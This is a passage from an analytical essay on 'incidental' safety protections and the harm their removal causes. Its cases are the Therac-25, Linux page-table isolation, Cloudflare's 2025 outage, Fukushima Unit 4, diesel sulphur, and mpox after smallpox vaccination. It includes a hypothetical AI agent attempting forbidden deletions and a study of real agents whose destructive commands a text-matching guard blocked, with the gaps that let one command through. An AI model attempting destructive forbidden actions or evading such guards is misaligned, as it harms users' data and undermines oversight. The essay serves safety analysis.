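As these fuses show, years of use were poor evidence for AECL's decision. The Therac-20 had harmed nobody through this error, but its software had always run with the protective circuits in place, so its record couldn't establish that the routines were safe to reuse without them. When the FDA, the American regulator, asked for a test plan, AECL replied that none existed for the software alone because it had tested hardware and software "separately and together over many years". The manager in charge of quality apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained any routines from the Therac-20.

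It is debatable whether this protection was incidental. A circuit that monitors the sweeping of the beam is meant to prevent a concentrated beam, which the editing error could produce, so in that sense it did its intended job. But the safety features came from machines that hospitals had used without computers, so their designers could hardly have been thinking of programming errors, and neither was AECL when it analysed the new machine. The hardware was designed to prevent a dangerous beam, and only incidentally protected against programming errors that could cause one. If someone at AECL had asked what the circuits were for, they would have got the correct answer, and the computer would still have looked like a good substitute.

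#### Fixes that came too early or too late

After the accident in Hamilton, AECL suspected a faulty switch that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure, but they redesigned the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima developed strange burns that December, the staff ruled out an overdose. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had trusted this figure. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended a turntable sensor independent of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install an independent interlock, but AECL didn't. A clinic in Vancouver had fitted an extra interlock that checked the electron gun's current. AECL called this interlock redundant, but the users disagreed.

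The company first responded to Tyler with a workaround, a letter telling hospitals to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and tape the switch underneath so that it couldn't make contact. The FDA found the letter inadequate because it didn't describe the defect or explain why the key should be disabled, so a technician who had read only the letter might well have repaired the keyboard.

The lasting fix included two hardware safeguards, a sensor for the turntable and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse. AECL had planned the shutdown circuit after the accidents in Tyler but had not installed it by January 1987. According to an AECL manager, the changes planned then would also have prevented the last accident in Yakima, even though a different error caused it. This makes sense, because a circuit that measures the beam can stop an overdose whichever line of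 code is wrong. Anthropic's workaround was useful for a similar reason.

Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Decades later, in the retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still use. Such a backup may look like the circuits on the Therac-20, but a programming error can disable it along with the function it is meant to guard.

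### Page-table isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and ordinary programs may not read its memory. Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into locations on the memory chips. For many years, Linux included the kernel's memory in every program's page tables, marked as forbidden, which made it quick to switch between a program and the kernel. An attacker exploiting a kernel bug usually has to know where the kernel's code is, so Linux also places the kernel at a random address each time the computer starts, a defence called kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR).

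Researchers found several ways around KASLR. In one, a program tries to reach a forbidden address and measures how long the processor takes to handle the attempt. The time differs slightly depending on whether the page tables contain an entry for that address, so the program can search for the kernel without reading it. On 4 May 2017, Gruss (2017) wrote in *x86_64*, an e-mail to Linux developers, that many researchers considered KASLR basically dead. He and his colleagues at Graz University of Technology proposed a change called KAISER to rescue it.

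*KASLR is Dead* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues) describes how KAISER separates the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. Each program gets two sets of page tables. While the program is running, the processor uses a set that leaves out almost all of the kernel. When the program asks the kernel to do something, such as open a file, the processor switches to the full set, then back again afterwards. An attacker who times attempts to access forbidden addresses then learns very little, because hardly any of them are mapped. The switching makes every request to the kernel take longer. *KAISER*, an article about the proposal, also presented it as a defence against leaked addresses, and added that the first version wasn't yet suitable for the main Linux kernel.

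In January 2018 a group that included several of KAISER's inventors disclosed a much more serious attack, Meltdown. To save time, processors start on instructions before they finish checking whether the program is allowed to run them, and discard the results if it isn't. On vulnerable processors, which included most of Intel's at the time, a program could use such instructions to fetch forbidden data from the kernel, then reconstruct the discarded data from traces left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used memory. Meltdown could therefore expose the contents of the kernel's memory, including passwords, whereas the earlier attacks had revealed only where the kernel was.

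The paper on Meltdown reported that KAISER also impeded this attack, although its inventors had built it for another purpose. A processor can't fetch data through page tables that don't lead to it, even if it checks permissions too late. KAISER, renamed kernel page-table isolation, became the standard fix for Meltdown in Linux.

Page-table isolation's protection against Meltdown began as a coincidence and became its official purpose, much as GitLab's snapshots became its backups. GitLab still needed copies of its database for testing and kept making them, whereas the original purpose of page-table isolation became less prominent. In 2023 Liu, Ravichandran and Yan wrote that isolation was "originally introduced to defend against the 2018 Meltdown attack". That fairly describes why Linux adopted it, but Gruss and his colleagues had proposed it eight months before Meltdown became public, to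 defend against attacks on KASLR. The description accompanying the patch by Fellner, Lipp and colleagues in a Linux source tree still refers to attacks on KASLR, so a programmer's understanding of what isolation is for depends on which source they read.

The difference matters because Intel later fixed Meltdown in its processors, as *Store To Leak Forwarding There And Back Again* (Canella, 2020) describes. By default, Linux turns isolation on only if the processor is vulnerable to Meltdown. On a newer processor, isolation stays off unless an administrator enables it at startup, so the kernel's memory is back in every program's page tables. The developers who chose this default had sound evidence that isolation was no longer needed against Meltdown, since the hardware blocks the attack, but that evidence doesn't show whether a program can still find the kernel's address.

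A program can often still find the kernel's address on processors with the hardware fix. In *KASLR*, Canella, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) described that fix and presented two new ways to defeat KASLR. They called the hardware protection "incomplete" and proposed a separate defence, FLARE, even for recent processors. FLARE fills the unused addresses in the kernel's range with entries that all lead to one reserved page, so that a program timing its attempts can't tell them from the addresses in use. Gruss and Schwarz, who helped design FLARE, had also worked on KAISER, which proposed isolation to hide the kernel's address three years earlier. FLARE was meant to do the same on machines where isolation was normally off.

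It is less clear how much protection these machines have lost, because isolation was never a complete defence against address leaks. In *TagBleed*, Koschel, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) found the kernel's address with isolation switched on, by exploiting the processor's store of recent address translations. Liu and colleagues point out that isolation makes the kernel harder to find, but that a few of its pages have to stay in the program's page tables so that the program can call it, which leaves an attacker something to look for. Isolation also slows the computer down, and many administrators would reasonably decline to accept that slowdown for a defence that a skilled attacker can get around.

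The Linux developers may have knowingly decided that hiding the kernel's address wasn't worth the delay, since KAISER's inventors had told them what it was for. Even so, the protection against address leaks on a vulnerable processor today is incidental, because the default depends only on whether the processor is vulnerable to Meltdown. An owner who replaces that processor with one that isn't vulnerable loses that protection by default.

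### Retirement, replacement and a change of purpose

Even conclusive proof that its engineers had fixed the rounding mismatch would not have helped Anthropic, because the fault in approximate top-k would still have been there. The same is true of the Linux developers and Meltdown. By contrast, AECL's evidence was poor even for the claim it was meant to support. A serious analysis of the software might have found the editing error before any patient was hurt.

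Looking up why a control exists would have had a different result in each case. Anthropic's engineers knew exactly why they had added the workaround, and that knowledge led them to remove it. AECL could not have looked up the missing circuits on the Therac-25, because they had never been part of it. Someone would have had to list the Therac-20's safeguards and ask what each one was catching in practice. The blown fuses in Chicago were part of the answer, but the staff there had no reason to report them as a safety issue. The usual explanation for page-table isolation is Meltdown, which leads people to think that a processor immune to Meltdown doesn't need isolation.

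The cases also differ in how easily people could restore what they had lost. Anthropic could go back to its old code, and did so for Haiku 3.5 within about ten days. An administrator who wants page-table isolation on a new processor only has to change a setting and restart the computer. Leaving the hardware out of the Therac-25's design had been easy, but to add it AECL had to design new circuits, satisfy regulators in two countries and refit machines already in hospitals. All the corrections, including a proper safety analysis, took more than two years from the accidents in Tyler. In the meantime, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had to ask hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

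## When the flaw being repaired was itself the protection

Repairing a flaw can also remove a protection that nobody designed, as with GitLab's lagging secondary. At Cloudflare, an internet company, the flaw was a database that hid some of its tables, and in diesel fuel it was an impurity. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the flaw was a late maintenance job, which left water where the plant soon needed it.

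### Cloudflare's duplicate rows

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, much of its network failed for about three hours, and visitors to its customers' sites saw an error page. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traced the failure to an improvement in database permissions.

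The failure began in Bot Management, a product that scores every request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. A machine learning model calculates the score from traits of the request, called features, and reads the list of features from a file. Attackers change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

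To make the file, a program queried a database for the names of the columns in a table called http_requests_features. The database software, ClickHouse, can spread a large table over many machines. Users then query a "distributed" table, which passes their query to the underlying tables that hold the data. Cloudflare kept its distributed tables in a database called default and the underlying tables in another called r0, so the same columns appeared in both. The program's query specified the table but not the database, so as written it covered both sets of columns.

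The query was wrong, but it had always correctly returned only one set of columns, because users could see descriptions only of the tables in default. They could already reach the data in r0 through the distributed tables, but ClickHouse left r0 out when they asked which columns existed. Prince writes that there were "assumptions made in the past" that such a list would cover only default.

Queries to the distributed tables ran through a shared system account. Cloudflare's engineers wanted each query to run under the account of the user who sent it, so that they could limit individual users and keep one person's bad query from affecting everyone else. As part of this work, at 11:05 UTC, they began giving users explicit access to the tables in r0. Users could now see an accurate description of everything they had access to, and the query began to return the columns from r0 as well.

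The machines that handle traffic reserve memory for the features in advance and accept at most 200. Cloudflare was using about 60, so the limit looked generous. (Prince says the number of rows more than doubled, but twice 60 is only 120, and he doesn't explain how it passed 200.) When the new file exceeded the limit, the check returned an error. The latest version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites, had no code to handle the error and crashed. An older version, which Cloudflare was still phasing out, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

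Visitors to customers' sites began to see errors at 11:28, according to the timeline in the post. The engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster had answered the query. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made some staff suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside the company's network, also went down by coincidence. At 14:24 the engineers stopped producing new files, and at 14:30 they sent out an old one they knew was good. The last services recovered at 17:06.

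Engineers introduce changes gradually to limit the damage from a mistake, but here the precaution did little good. Although the permissions reached the database cluster one part at a time, the file went to the whole network within minutes, so one updated part was enough to spread the error everywhere. The resulting on-and-off failures also made the cause harder to find.

Keeping the tables hidden had masked the mistake in the query, though nobody had kept them hidden for that reason. This is also an example of Hyrum's law, because the query relied on behaviour that nobody had promised. Cloudflare's planned repairs deal mostly with what happens after a bad file appears. The company committed to checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, adding more switches to turn features off across the network, and reviewing how each part of the proxy handles errors. These measures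 should help whatever produces the bad file. Prince's list doesn't include a search for other queries that relied on the old permissions, though the company may well have made one.

### The late job at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the fuel in the three reactors that had been running melted. The reactor in Unit 4 had been shut down for maintenance since 30 November, and workers had moved all its fuel to a storage pool high in the building. Used fuel continues to give off heat, and without power for the cooling system the pool water began to warm and evaporate. Unit 4's pool was the most worrying because it held a complete reactor core as well as older fuel, and produced twice as much heat as any other pool at the plant.

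The reactor well is beside the pool, and a short canal with two gates connects them. The well is a large cavity above the reactor that stays dry during normal operation. The workers were replacing the core shroud, a large structure inside the reactor, and had flooded the well and a neighbouring pit to shield themselves from radiation, as von Hippel and Schoeppner explain in *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*.

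Under the original plan, the well would have been empty when the tsunami came. *Fukushima No. 4 reactor saved by upgrade mishap*, an Asahi Shimbun article by Okuyama, reports that workers were due to close off the pit and drain the well by 7 March. But when they were about to insert a tool for cutting up the shroud, they found that its guiding equipment was the wrong size. They had to rework it, so the well was still full on 11 March.

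The gates between the well and the pool seal in only one direction. Normally the water in the pool presses them against their seals, which keeps it from escaping into the well. As the pool evaporated, its surface fell below the water in the well, and the pressure reversed. The gates shifted enough to let water past the seals and into the pool. The US National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016) modelled the flow and estimated that between 650 and 710 tonnes leaked in from 16 March to 21 April, about half the volume of the pool.

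The operators were adding water too, but they didn't know how much the pool held. From 20 March they tried water cannons and a fire engine, with limited success, and from 22 March they used a concrete pump truck. They judged the level from a gauge in an overflow tank. Some of the water they sprayed ran across the floor and down the drains into that tank, so the pool seemed full when it wasn't. They began to measure the pool's level directly on 12 April. The committee estimated that the water fell from its usual 7 metres above the fuel racks to less than 2 metres in mid-April.

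The committee also ran its model without the leak, and the water dropped below the top of the fuel in early April. Von Hippel, who sat on the committee, and Schoeppner calculate that the upper half of the fuel would have been exposed by about 8 April, at which point its metal casing would have reacted with steam and caught fire. They estimate that the authorities would have had to relocate 1.6 million people, even though the wind was blowing mostly out to sea at the time.

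These figures are rough because nobody measured how much water the earthquake and a later explosion had splashed out of the pool, and the amount the operators added is uncertain by at least 940 tonnes, more than the entire leak. In its analysis, the committee calls the leak "essential" for keeping the fuel covered, but it formally finds only that the leak may have prevented exposure until the operators could add water. It also couldn't rule out that some of the fuel was exposed for a time despite the leak, though not enough to damage it.

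Unit 4 is the reverse of a lapse, because the flaw was still there when its protection was needed. If the guiding equipment had fitted, the workers would have finished this stage on time and removed the water. The National Academies call the leak "fortuitous", and luck describes it better than incidental protection does. The water's lasting purpose was to shield the workers, but it stayed for the four extra days only because the equipment was the wrong size.

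Letting maintenance run late or leaving the gates as they were would not be a sensible way to preserve this protection. The accident pushed one of the gates in Unit 3 out of place. The committee warns that a damaged gate next to an empty well could let a pool drain almost to the racks within hours, so the same weakness can protect the fuel or expose it, depending on which side has more water. The committee instead recommended instruments to monitor the pools during an accident, and ways of adding water when people can't get near them.

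### Why a review of the change finds nothing

When a careful organisation reviews a proposed change, reviewers usually ask which safeguards it would remove or weaken. At Cloudflare the answer would have been "none", because the change made the controls on users more precise. A reviewer would also have checked whether the change gave anyone access to data they shouldn't see. It didn't, because the users already had access. If a reviewer had noted the missing descriptions of r0 at all, it would have been as a problem to fix.

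Asking why the flaw is there doesn't help much either. The principle of Chesterton's fence depends on somebody having put up the fence for a reason that a later owner can find out. The guiding equipment at Fukushima was the wrong size by mistake, and an investigator who learned this would have had one more reason to correct it.

A repair also tends to look safe because it brings a system closer to its design. A running plant normally has an empty reactor well, and a user is supposed to see every table they have permission to access. Reviewers compare the planned result with the design and find that the two match. But people have been relying on the system with its flaw, and the design doesn't show what that flaw has been preventing. An AI system's limited ability can also protect people in this way while its developers see it only as a shortcoming to overcome.

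It is more useful to ask what else will behave differently once the flaw is gone. At Cloudflare, engineers could have run the existing queries under the old and new permissions and compared the results. The duplicate rows would have been obvious even to someone who knew nothing about Bot Management. Engineers can't test a real accident at a nuclear plant, so they have to work through each stage of a maintenance job on paper and ask what would happen to the pool if the power failed at that point. The committee recommended something similar when it called for an assessment of how the gates would hold up in a severe accident during every phase of a reactor's operating cycle.

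Investigating every flaw before repairing it would be impractical. Most flaws protect nobody, and customers would be left with many unfixed faults. The effort is easier to justify for a flaw that has been present for years, because other things have had time to become dependent on it, and for a repair whose effects spread too fast to stop. Cloudflare's change could affect any program that queried the database for a list of columns, and one of those programs supplied the whole network.

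### What came out of diesel along with the sulphur

The oil industry had to ask this question about diesel. Diesel contains sulphur from crude oil, which pollutes the air when engines burn the fuel. The American limit was 500 parts of sulphur per million until 2006, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began phasing in a limit of 15 over several years.

Refineries remove the sulphur by treating the fuel with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. The hydrogen combines with the sulphur to form a gas, which is easy to separate from the liquid. But the treatment also destroys traces of other compounds, especially some that contain oxygen or nitrogen. These compounds cling to metal and form a thin film that reduces wear. Many diesel engines have fuel pumps that depend on the fuel itself for lubrication, and the cleaner fuel can wear them out. The destroyed compounds provided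 most of the protection that people often attribute to the sulphur.

The treatment also makes the fuel conduct electricity less well. Fuel picks up an electric charge as it flows through pipes and filters. The charge drains away through the metal walls of the tank if the fuel conducts well enough, but otherwise it can build up until it makes a spark. Diesel gives off too little vapour to catch fire easily at ordinary temperatures, but a tanker lorry that has just delivered petrol may still be full of petrol vapour when someone loads it with diesel.

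The American standard for diesel fuel, ASTM D975, gained requirements for both lubrication and conductivity. To test lubrication, a laboratory rubs a small steel ball against a steel disc in the fuel at 60°C, and the worn patch on the ball may be at most 520 micrometres wide. The lubrication requirement took effect at the start of 2005, more than a year before the new sulphur limit. The standard also sets a minimum conductivity of 25 picosiemens per metre. Suppliers can meet both requirements with additives. They also blend in biodiesel, fuel made from vegetable oils or animal fats, partly because it restores some of the lost lubrication, according to EPA's *Investigation Of Corrosion-Influencing Factors In Underground Storage Tanks With Diesel Service* (2016).

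The standard sets limits on wear and conductivity and lets suppliers decide how to meet them. This is better than trying to preserve the old compounds, whose amounts varied with the crude oil and the refinery. Anyone can now test a sample, and the protection is required in its own right, so it no longer depends on how much sulphur the fuel contains. Engineers knew what the treatment would remove and could add a substitute, so nobody had to choose between cleaner air and working fuel pumps.

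#### Corrosion in the storage tanks

The engineers may have missed a further loss. In 2007, the year after the cleaner fuel arrived, owners of underground diesel tanks began to report severe corrosion on metal parts above the fuel. Until then, people in the industry had thought corrosion in diesel tanks mainly affected the bottom, where water collects. EPA heard that owners had to replace some new pumps after as little as six months.

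In January and February 2015, EPA's field teams inspected 42 tanks (24 fibreglass and 18 steel) at 40 sites around the country. They lowered video cameras inside and sampled the fuel, the vapour and any water. Three assessors rated the corrosion from the videos as minimal, moderate or severe. They found moderate or severe corrosion in 35 tanks, or 83 percent, but before the inspections fewer than a quarter of the owners had reported knowing of any. The corrosion affected parts including valves that prevent overfilling and probes that help detect leaks, so it could also disable safeguards against a spill.

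Sulphur may have been keeping microbes in check. Earlier research suggested that they could flourish in the cleaner fuel and make corrosion more likely. An industry group that examined six tanks in 2012 proposed that bacteria in the water at the bottom were turning ethanol into acetic acid, which evaporated and settled on the metal above. Other microbes might feed on biodiesel. If this explanation is right, the sulphur had also been protecting the tanks, and nobody knew to replace that protection. Adding biodiesel would then have made up for one effect of removing the sulphur but worsened the microbial corrosion.

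EPA concluded only that microbes could be involved, and that its data "could not pinpoint a cause". Other things had changed besides sulphur. From the mid-2000s, Congress required suppliers to blend much more ethanol into petrol and biodiesel into diesel, and many filling stations began to keep diesel in tanks that had held petrol. Diesel isn't supposed to contain ethanol, but EPA found it in 90 percent of the samples, probably because lorries and tanks carried traces of it from one fuel to the other. Of everything EPA measured, particles and water in the fuel came closest to predicting which tanks had corroded, but neither result was statistically significant, and corrosion itself produces particles.

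The 83 percent figure also may not represent tanks nationally, because the sample wasn't random. Eight owners volunteered their tanks, and EPA had asked for sites with a history of corrosion because it wanted half the tanks to have known problems, though it found fewer than that. EPA declined to say whether the national figure would be higher or lower.

A comparison with the old fuel would have been more useful for judging sulphur's role, but by 2015 the tanks held the new kind. The lack of reports before 2007 is only weak evidence that earlier tanks had no corrosion in their upper parts. If most owners in 2015 didn't know what was happening inside their tanks, earlier owners could have missed it too.

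Engineers could add tests to the standard for the pump and static problems because they knew which properties the fuel had lost. They couldn't write one for the corrosion because its cause was unknown. EPA recommended that owners look inside their tanks as part of routine monitoring and referred them to industry guidance on keeping water out of the fuel. Keeping water out should slow the growth of microbes, whether or not sulphur once did.

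## Why the records show no danger until the protection ends

Before 2007, hardly anyone reported corrosion in the upper parts of diesel tanks. That would be expected if sulphur was preventing the corrosion, but also if the tanks needed no protection. Whenever incidental protection works well, it is hard to tell from the records whether there was any danger.

Suppose that hazard B would cause harm at a rate r without protection, and that a control built for hazard A stops a share c of the cases. People then observe harm at a rate of r(1 − c). Removing the control raises the rate to r, which is 1/(1 − c) times as high. The better the protection, therefore, the less evidence there is that anyone needs it, and the more the harm multiplies when it ends. With a control that stops half the cases, people still see plenty of accidents to learn from, and removing it only doubles the harm. With one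 that stops 99 percent, they see very few, and removing it multiplies the harm by a hundred.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a shell or a database, to maintain its software. The agent makes 10,000 runs a month and attempts a forbidden deletion in one of every 2,000, or five times a month. A person has to approve each change before it takes effect. The company added this step to keep its code readable, but the approvers also happen to stop 98 percent of the deletions, so the company loses data about once every ten months.

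Over six months, the company should expect 0.6 losses. If the losses occur independently, the chance of having none is e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent. Suppose a new version of the agent writes such clean code that nobody needs to review it for quality, but attempts deletions as often as before. The company drops the approval step, and losses rise to five a month, with the first coming after six days on average.

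Six months without a loss should not have reassured anyone very much. A manager who at first thought the agent was equally likely to behave like this or to never attempt a forbidden deletion should afterward be only about 65 percent confident that it is harmless.

### How much a clean record can rule out

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report a series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule of three, a formula by the statistician Hanley. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. This limit is the rate p that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

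The company's six months contain 60,000 runs, so the rule gives an upper limit of 1 loss in 20,000 runs with the approval step in place. To get the upper limit for attempts, the company has to divide by 0.02, the share that gets past the approvers, which gives 1 in 400. Without the step, that would mean up to 25 losses a month. The table shows how the limit depends on c.

| Share of attempts the step stops | Increase in losses if it goes | Highest attempt rate the clean record allows | Losses a month without the step, at that rate |
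|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 in 20,000 runs | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10-fold | 1 in 2,000 runs | 5 |
| 98% | 50-fold | 1 in 400 runs | 25 |
| 99.9% | 1,000-fold | 1 in 20 runs | 500 |

The company wouldn't know which row applies. Nobody thinks of the approval step as protection against deletions, so nobody has measured how many it stops. With c unknown, the clean record puts no useful limit on how often the agent attempts deletions. Even an agent that attempted one on every run could have a clean record if the approvers were good enough.

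These limits are upper bounds, not forecasts, and the true figure in the example is five losses a month. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the probability of events that have not yet happened, warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations. It recommends using all the available information instead, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". A company that planned for the worst figure in the table would never retire anything. But a candid estimate also requires some information about c, which the loss record doesn't contain.

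The rule also requires a known number of independent trials, which published results for AI systems don't always provide. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results that AI developers reported. OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A result of 0 percent reported without the number of trials might not mean zero events, because the developer could have rounded it.

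A record of zero successes, however well documented, applies only to the conditions of the test. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed ten out of ten tests at each stage. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than it was in the tests, which the tests can't check. A developer who tests an agent with an approval step and then deploys it without one can no longer rely on that assumption.

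### Counting what the control stops

Every deletion that the approvers stop is evidence of hazard B, but the records leave it out. If the company logged these deletions, it would find about 29 in six months. Adding any losses to that count and dividing by 60,000 runs would give an attempt rate of about 1 in 2,000, without the company needing to know c. Allowing for chance, the company could then expect between three and seven losses a month without the approval step. That range is a far better basis for a decision than a ceiling of 25 or no ceiling at all.

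The log has to record what each rejected change would have done and why the approver rejected it. An approver who rejects a script because it is untidy will write "untidy", and a later reader will count the rejection as a code quality problem. The Therac-20's blown fuses also showed that something had been stopped, but they didn't show why.

Logs from real agents show that counts of blocked commands can be useful but can also mislead. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied the AI agents that maintain his collection of notes and scripts. A guard program inspects their commands and blocks destructive ones. In 74 sessions over about three and a half weeks, it blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete a folder and its contents, and all four attempts to overwrite the files' shared history. This protection was deliberate, because he had built the guard for this purpose,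 but without the log these attempts would have been easy to overlook.

However, the guard looks for forbidden text, and once blocked a harmless edit to a document that quoted a forbidden command. It also missed a destructive command when certain options came before the part it was looking for. A raw count of blocks can therefore be too high or too low, so someone has to read at least a sample of the entries.

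### Smallpox vaccination and mpox

Researchers measured one public health hazard, mpox, both before and after most of the protection against it had gone. Mpox, formerly monkeypox, causes fever and a rash of pustules. People catch it from wild animals, probably mostly rodents, and from each other. The vaccine against smallpox, a related disease, also protects against mpox. The Democratic Republic of the Congo officially stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1980, after the world had eradicated smallpox.

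The experts who certified the eradication of smallpox knew that the smallpox vaccine protected against mpox, but decided that this did not justify continuing vaccination. The protection was still incidental, since the campaign had never depended on it, and ended because the campaign had succeeded. The campaign had also helped doctors to notice mpox. The first known human case was a baby boy in the DRC in 1970. According to *Monkeypox*, a review of the disease, his case would have gone unnoticed if the World Health Organization (WHO) had not been searching Africa for smallpox.

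WHO actively searched for mpox in the DRC from 1981 to 1986. In 1981, about 85 percent of people in the region studied had smallpox vaccination scars, so WHO was mostly measuring mpox in a protected population. A population loses this protection slowly, as vaccinated people die and children grow up without the vaccine. Researchers tried to allow for this by using the results to model an unvaccinated population, and concluded that the virus was very unlikely to sustain itself among humans. The active search then ended. But the model left out statistical uncertainty and could not account for future changes in the animals that carry the virus.

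#### The survey of 2005 to 2007

*Major increase in human monkeypox incidence* (Rimoin, Mulembakani and colleagues, 2010) reports a renewed search for mpox, from November 2005 to November 2007, in nine health zones of Sankuru, a forested district in the centre of the DRC. About 680,000 people lived in those zones. A trained officer in each zone travelled to examine suspected patients, record whether they had a vaccination scar and take samples. Laboratories confirmed 760 cases, an average of 5.5 a year for every 10,000 people.

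A comparable search had taken place in one zone, Kole, in the 1980s. The yearly rate there had since risen from 0.72 to 14.42 per 10,000, a 20-fold increase. Rimoin told the American broadcaster VOA that the projections made in the 1980s had never included such a rise.

Most of the unvaccinated were children, so Rimoin and colleagues compared people of similar ages to measure the vaccine's effect. Among those born before the programme ended, the yearly rate of mpox was 0.78 per 10,000 for people with a vaccination scar and 4.05 for people without one. This implies that the vaccine still prevented about 81 percent of cases more than 25 years later (margin of error 68 to 88 percent). The difference was clearest in people aged 30 or over. This wasn't a controlled trial, and villages the vaccinators missed may also have had more contact with wild animals. But WHO's search in the 1980s found a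 similar figure, 85 percent. *Robust Adaptive Immunity to MPXV in Older People* supports this with laboratory evidence. People aged 79 to 94 who were vaccinated as children still had immune responses to the mpox virus, while unvaccinated people had none.

#### How much of the rise the vaccine explains

The formula gives a rough check. By the second survey, the share of people with a vaccination scar had fallen from 84.7 to 24.5 percent. If the vaccine prevents 81 percent of cases among vaccinated people, it was preventing about 68 percent of all cases in 1981 and 20 percent by the second survey. The share it did not prevent therefore rose from 32 to 80 percent, which would make mpox two and a half times as common, far short of 20 times.

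Part of the gap may arise because the formula assumes that cases are independent. A vaccine that prevents one infection also prevents those that the patient would have passed on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each patient would infect 0.8 others if nobody were protected. With 68 percent of people protected, each patient infects about 0.25 others, and an infection from an animal leads to 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3, cases before the outbreak dies out. With 20 percent protected, it leads to about 2.8. Together with the loss of direct protection, this would make mpox about five times as common. Where harm can spread, removing a control can therefore increase it by more than the factor 1/(1 − c).

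The rise in mpox among small children also suggests that something besides the loss of direct protection was involved. By the end of WHO's search, children under five had been born after routine vaccination stopped, so they had little direct protection to lose. Yet the rate in that age group in Kole rose 14-fold between the two surveys. Small children may have been catching mpox from animals, or from parents and older siblings who would once have been immune.

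Rimoin and colleagues give reasons to suspect animals. Loggers and farmers had cleared forest, which may have brought people closer to squirrels and other carriers, and war and poverty had made families rely more on hunting. Rates were highest among boys and young men in forested areas, which is consistent with who hunts. Better detection is a less likely explanation, because WHO's programme had more money and staff and paid a reward worth $90 for each reported case. However, the team chose Sankuru partly because most reported outbreaks since 1996 had come from there, so it was more likely to show a large rise than a district chosen at random.

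#### Later evidence

Outside these surveys, the DRC relies on health centres to report suspected mpox cases, and those reports increased. In *Evolution of a Disease Surveillance System*, Hoff, Doshi and colleagues (2017) tested whether the centres had just become better at reporting. They compared mpox with tetanus and sudden paralysis, whose true rates they did not expect to rise. From 2008 to 2013, reported mpox increased by about 6 percent a year, while reports of the other two fell slightly. Hoff and colleagues concluded that the rise in mpox was probably real.

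In *Suspected and confirmed mpox cases in DR Congo*, Bangwen, Diavita and colleagues (2025) counted nearly 61,000 suspected cases from 2010 to 2023, with the yearly rate rising from 3.0 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. Laboratories tested only 12 percent of the suspected cases and confirmed 57 percent of those. The typical age of confirmed patients barely changed, but the 95th percentile rose by more than half a year annually. Lost immunity should produce this pattern, as the first people to miss the vaccine grow older. But Bangwen said in a press release, quoted by the medical news site Healio in 2024, that new hotspots were appearing in grasslands, whereas mpox used to be a disease of the forest. A lack of vaccination doesn't explain that shift, because it affects the whole country.

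In 2022, a strain of mpox from West Africa caused a worldwide outbreak. McQuiston, McCollum and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Mpox in a Post-Smallpox World*, argue that falling immunity since the end of smallpox vaccination plays a key role in these changes. According to *Mpox seroprevalence among sex workers and men who have sex with men*, small clusters used to die out by themselves, but in 2024 sustained spread between people began in the cities of Kinshasa and Goma.

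Eleven African countries confirmed 1,153 cases in the six weeks to 16 August 2026, 785 of them in Madagascar and only 41 in the DRC, according to WHO figures reported by allAfrica (2026). WHO cautioned that late reports and reduced surveillance could make these figures too low. They also cover only confirmed cases, so they can't be compared with the DRC's earlier totals of suspected cases.

There is therefore strong evidence that the vaccine protected people against mpox, but nobody has established how much of the rise came from withdrawing it. The rise also doesn't prove that the DRC should have kept vaccinating everyone. The old vaccine has known side effects and is unsafe for people with weakened immune systems. Rimoin and colleagues instead proposed newer vaccines for those most at risk. The decision to stop looking for mpox in 1986 is harder to defend, because it left the country without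 reliable figures just as the protection was fading.

### Which removals people write about

Evidence is also missing about controls that were removed without harm. Companies publish incident reports when something goes wrong, as Cloudflare did after its outage and Anthropic did after its sampling bug, but not when engineers delete an old workaround without consequences. Suppose a company retires 200 controls in a year, and two of the removals cause outages. Outsiders would read the same two reports if the company had retired only those two controls, so they can't tell from the reports that only 1 percent of the removals caused harm.

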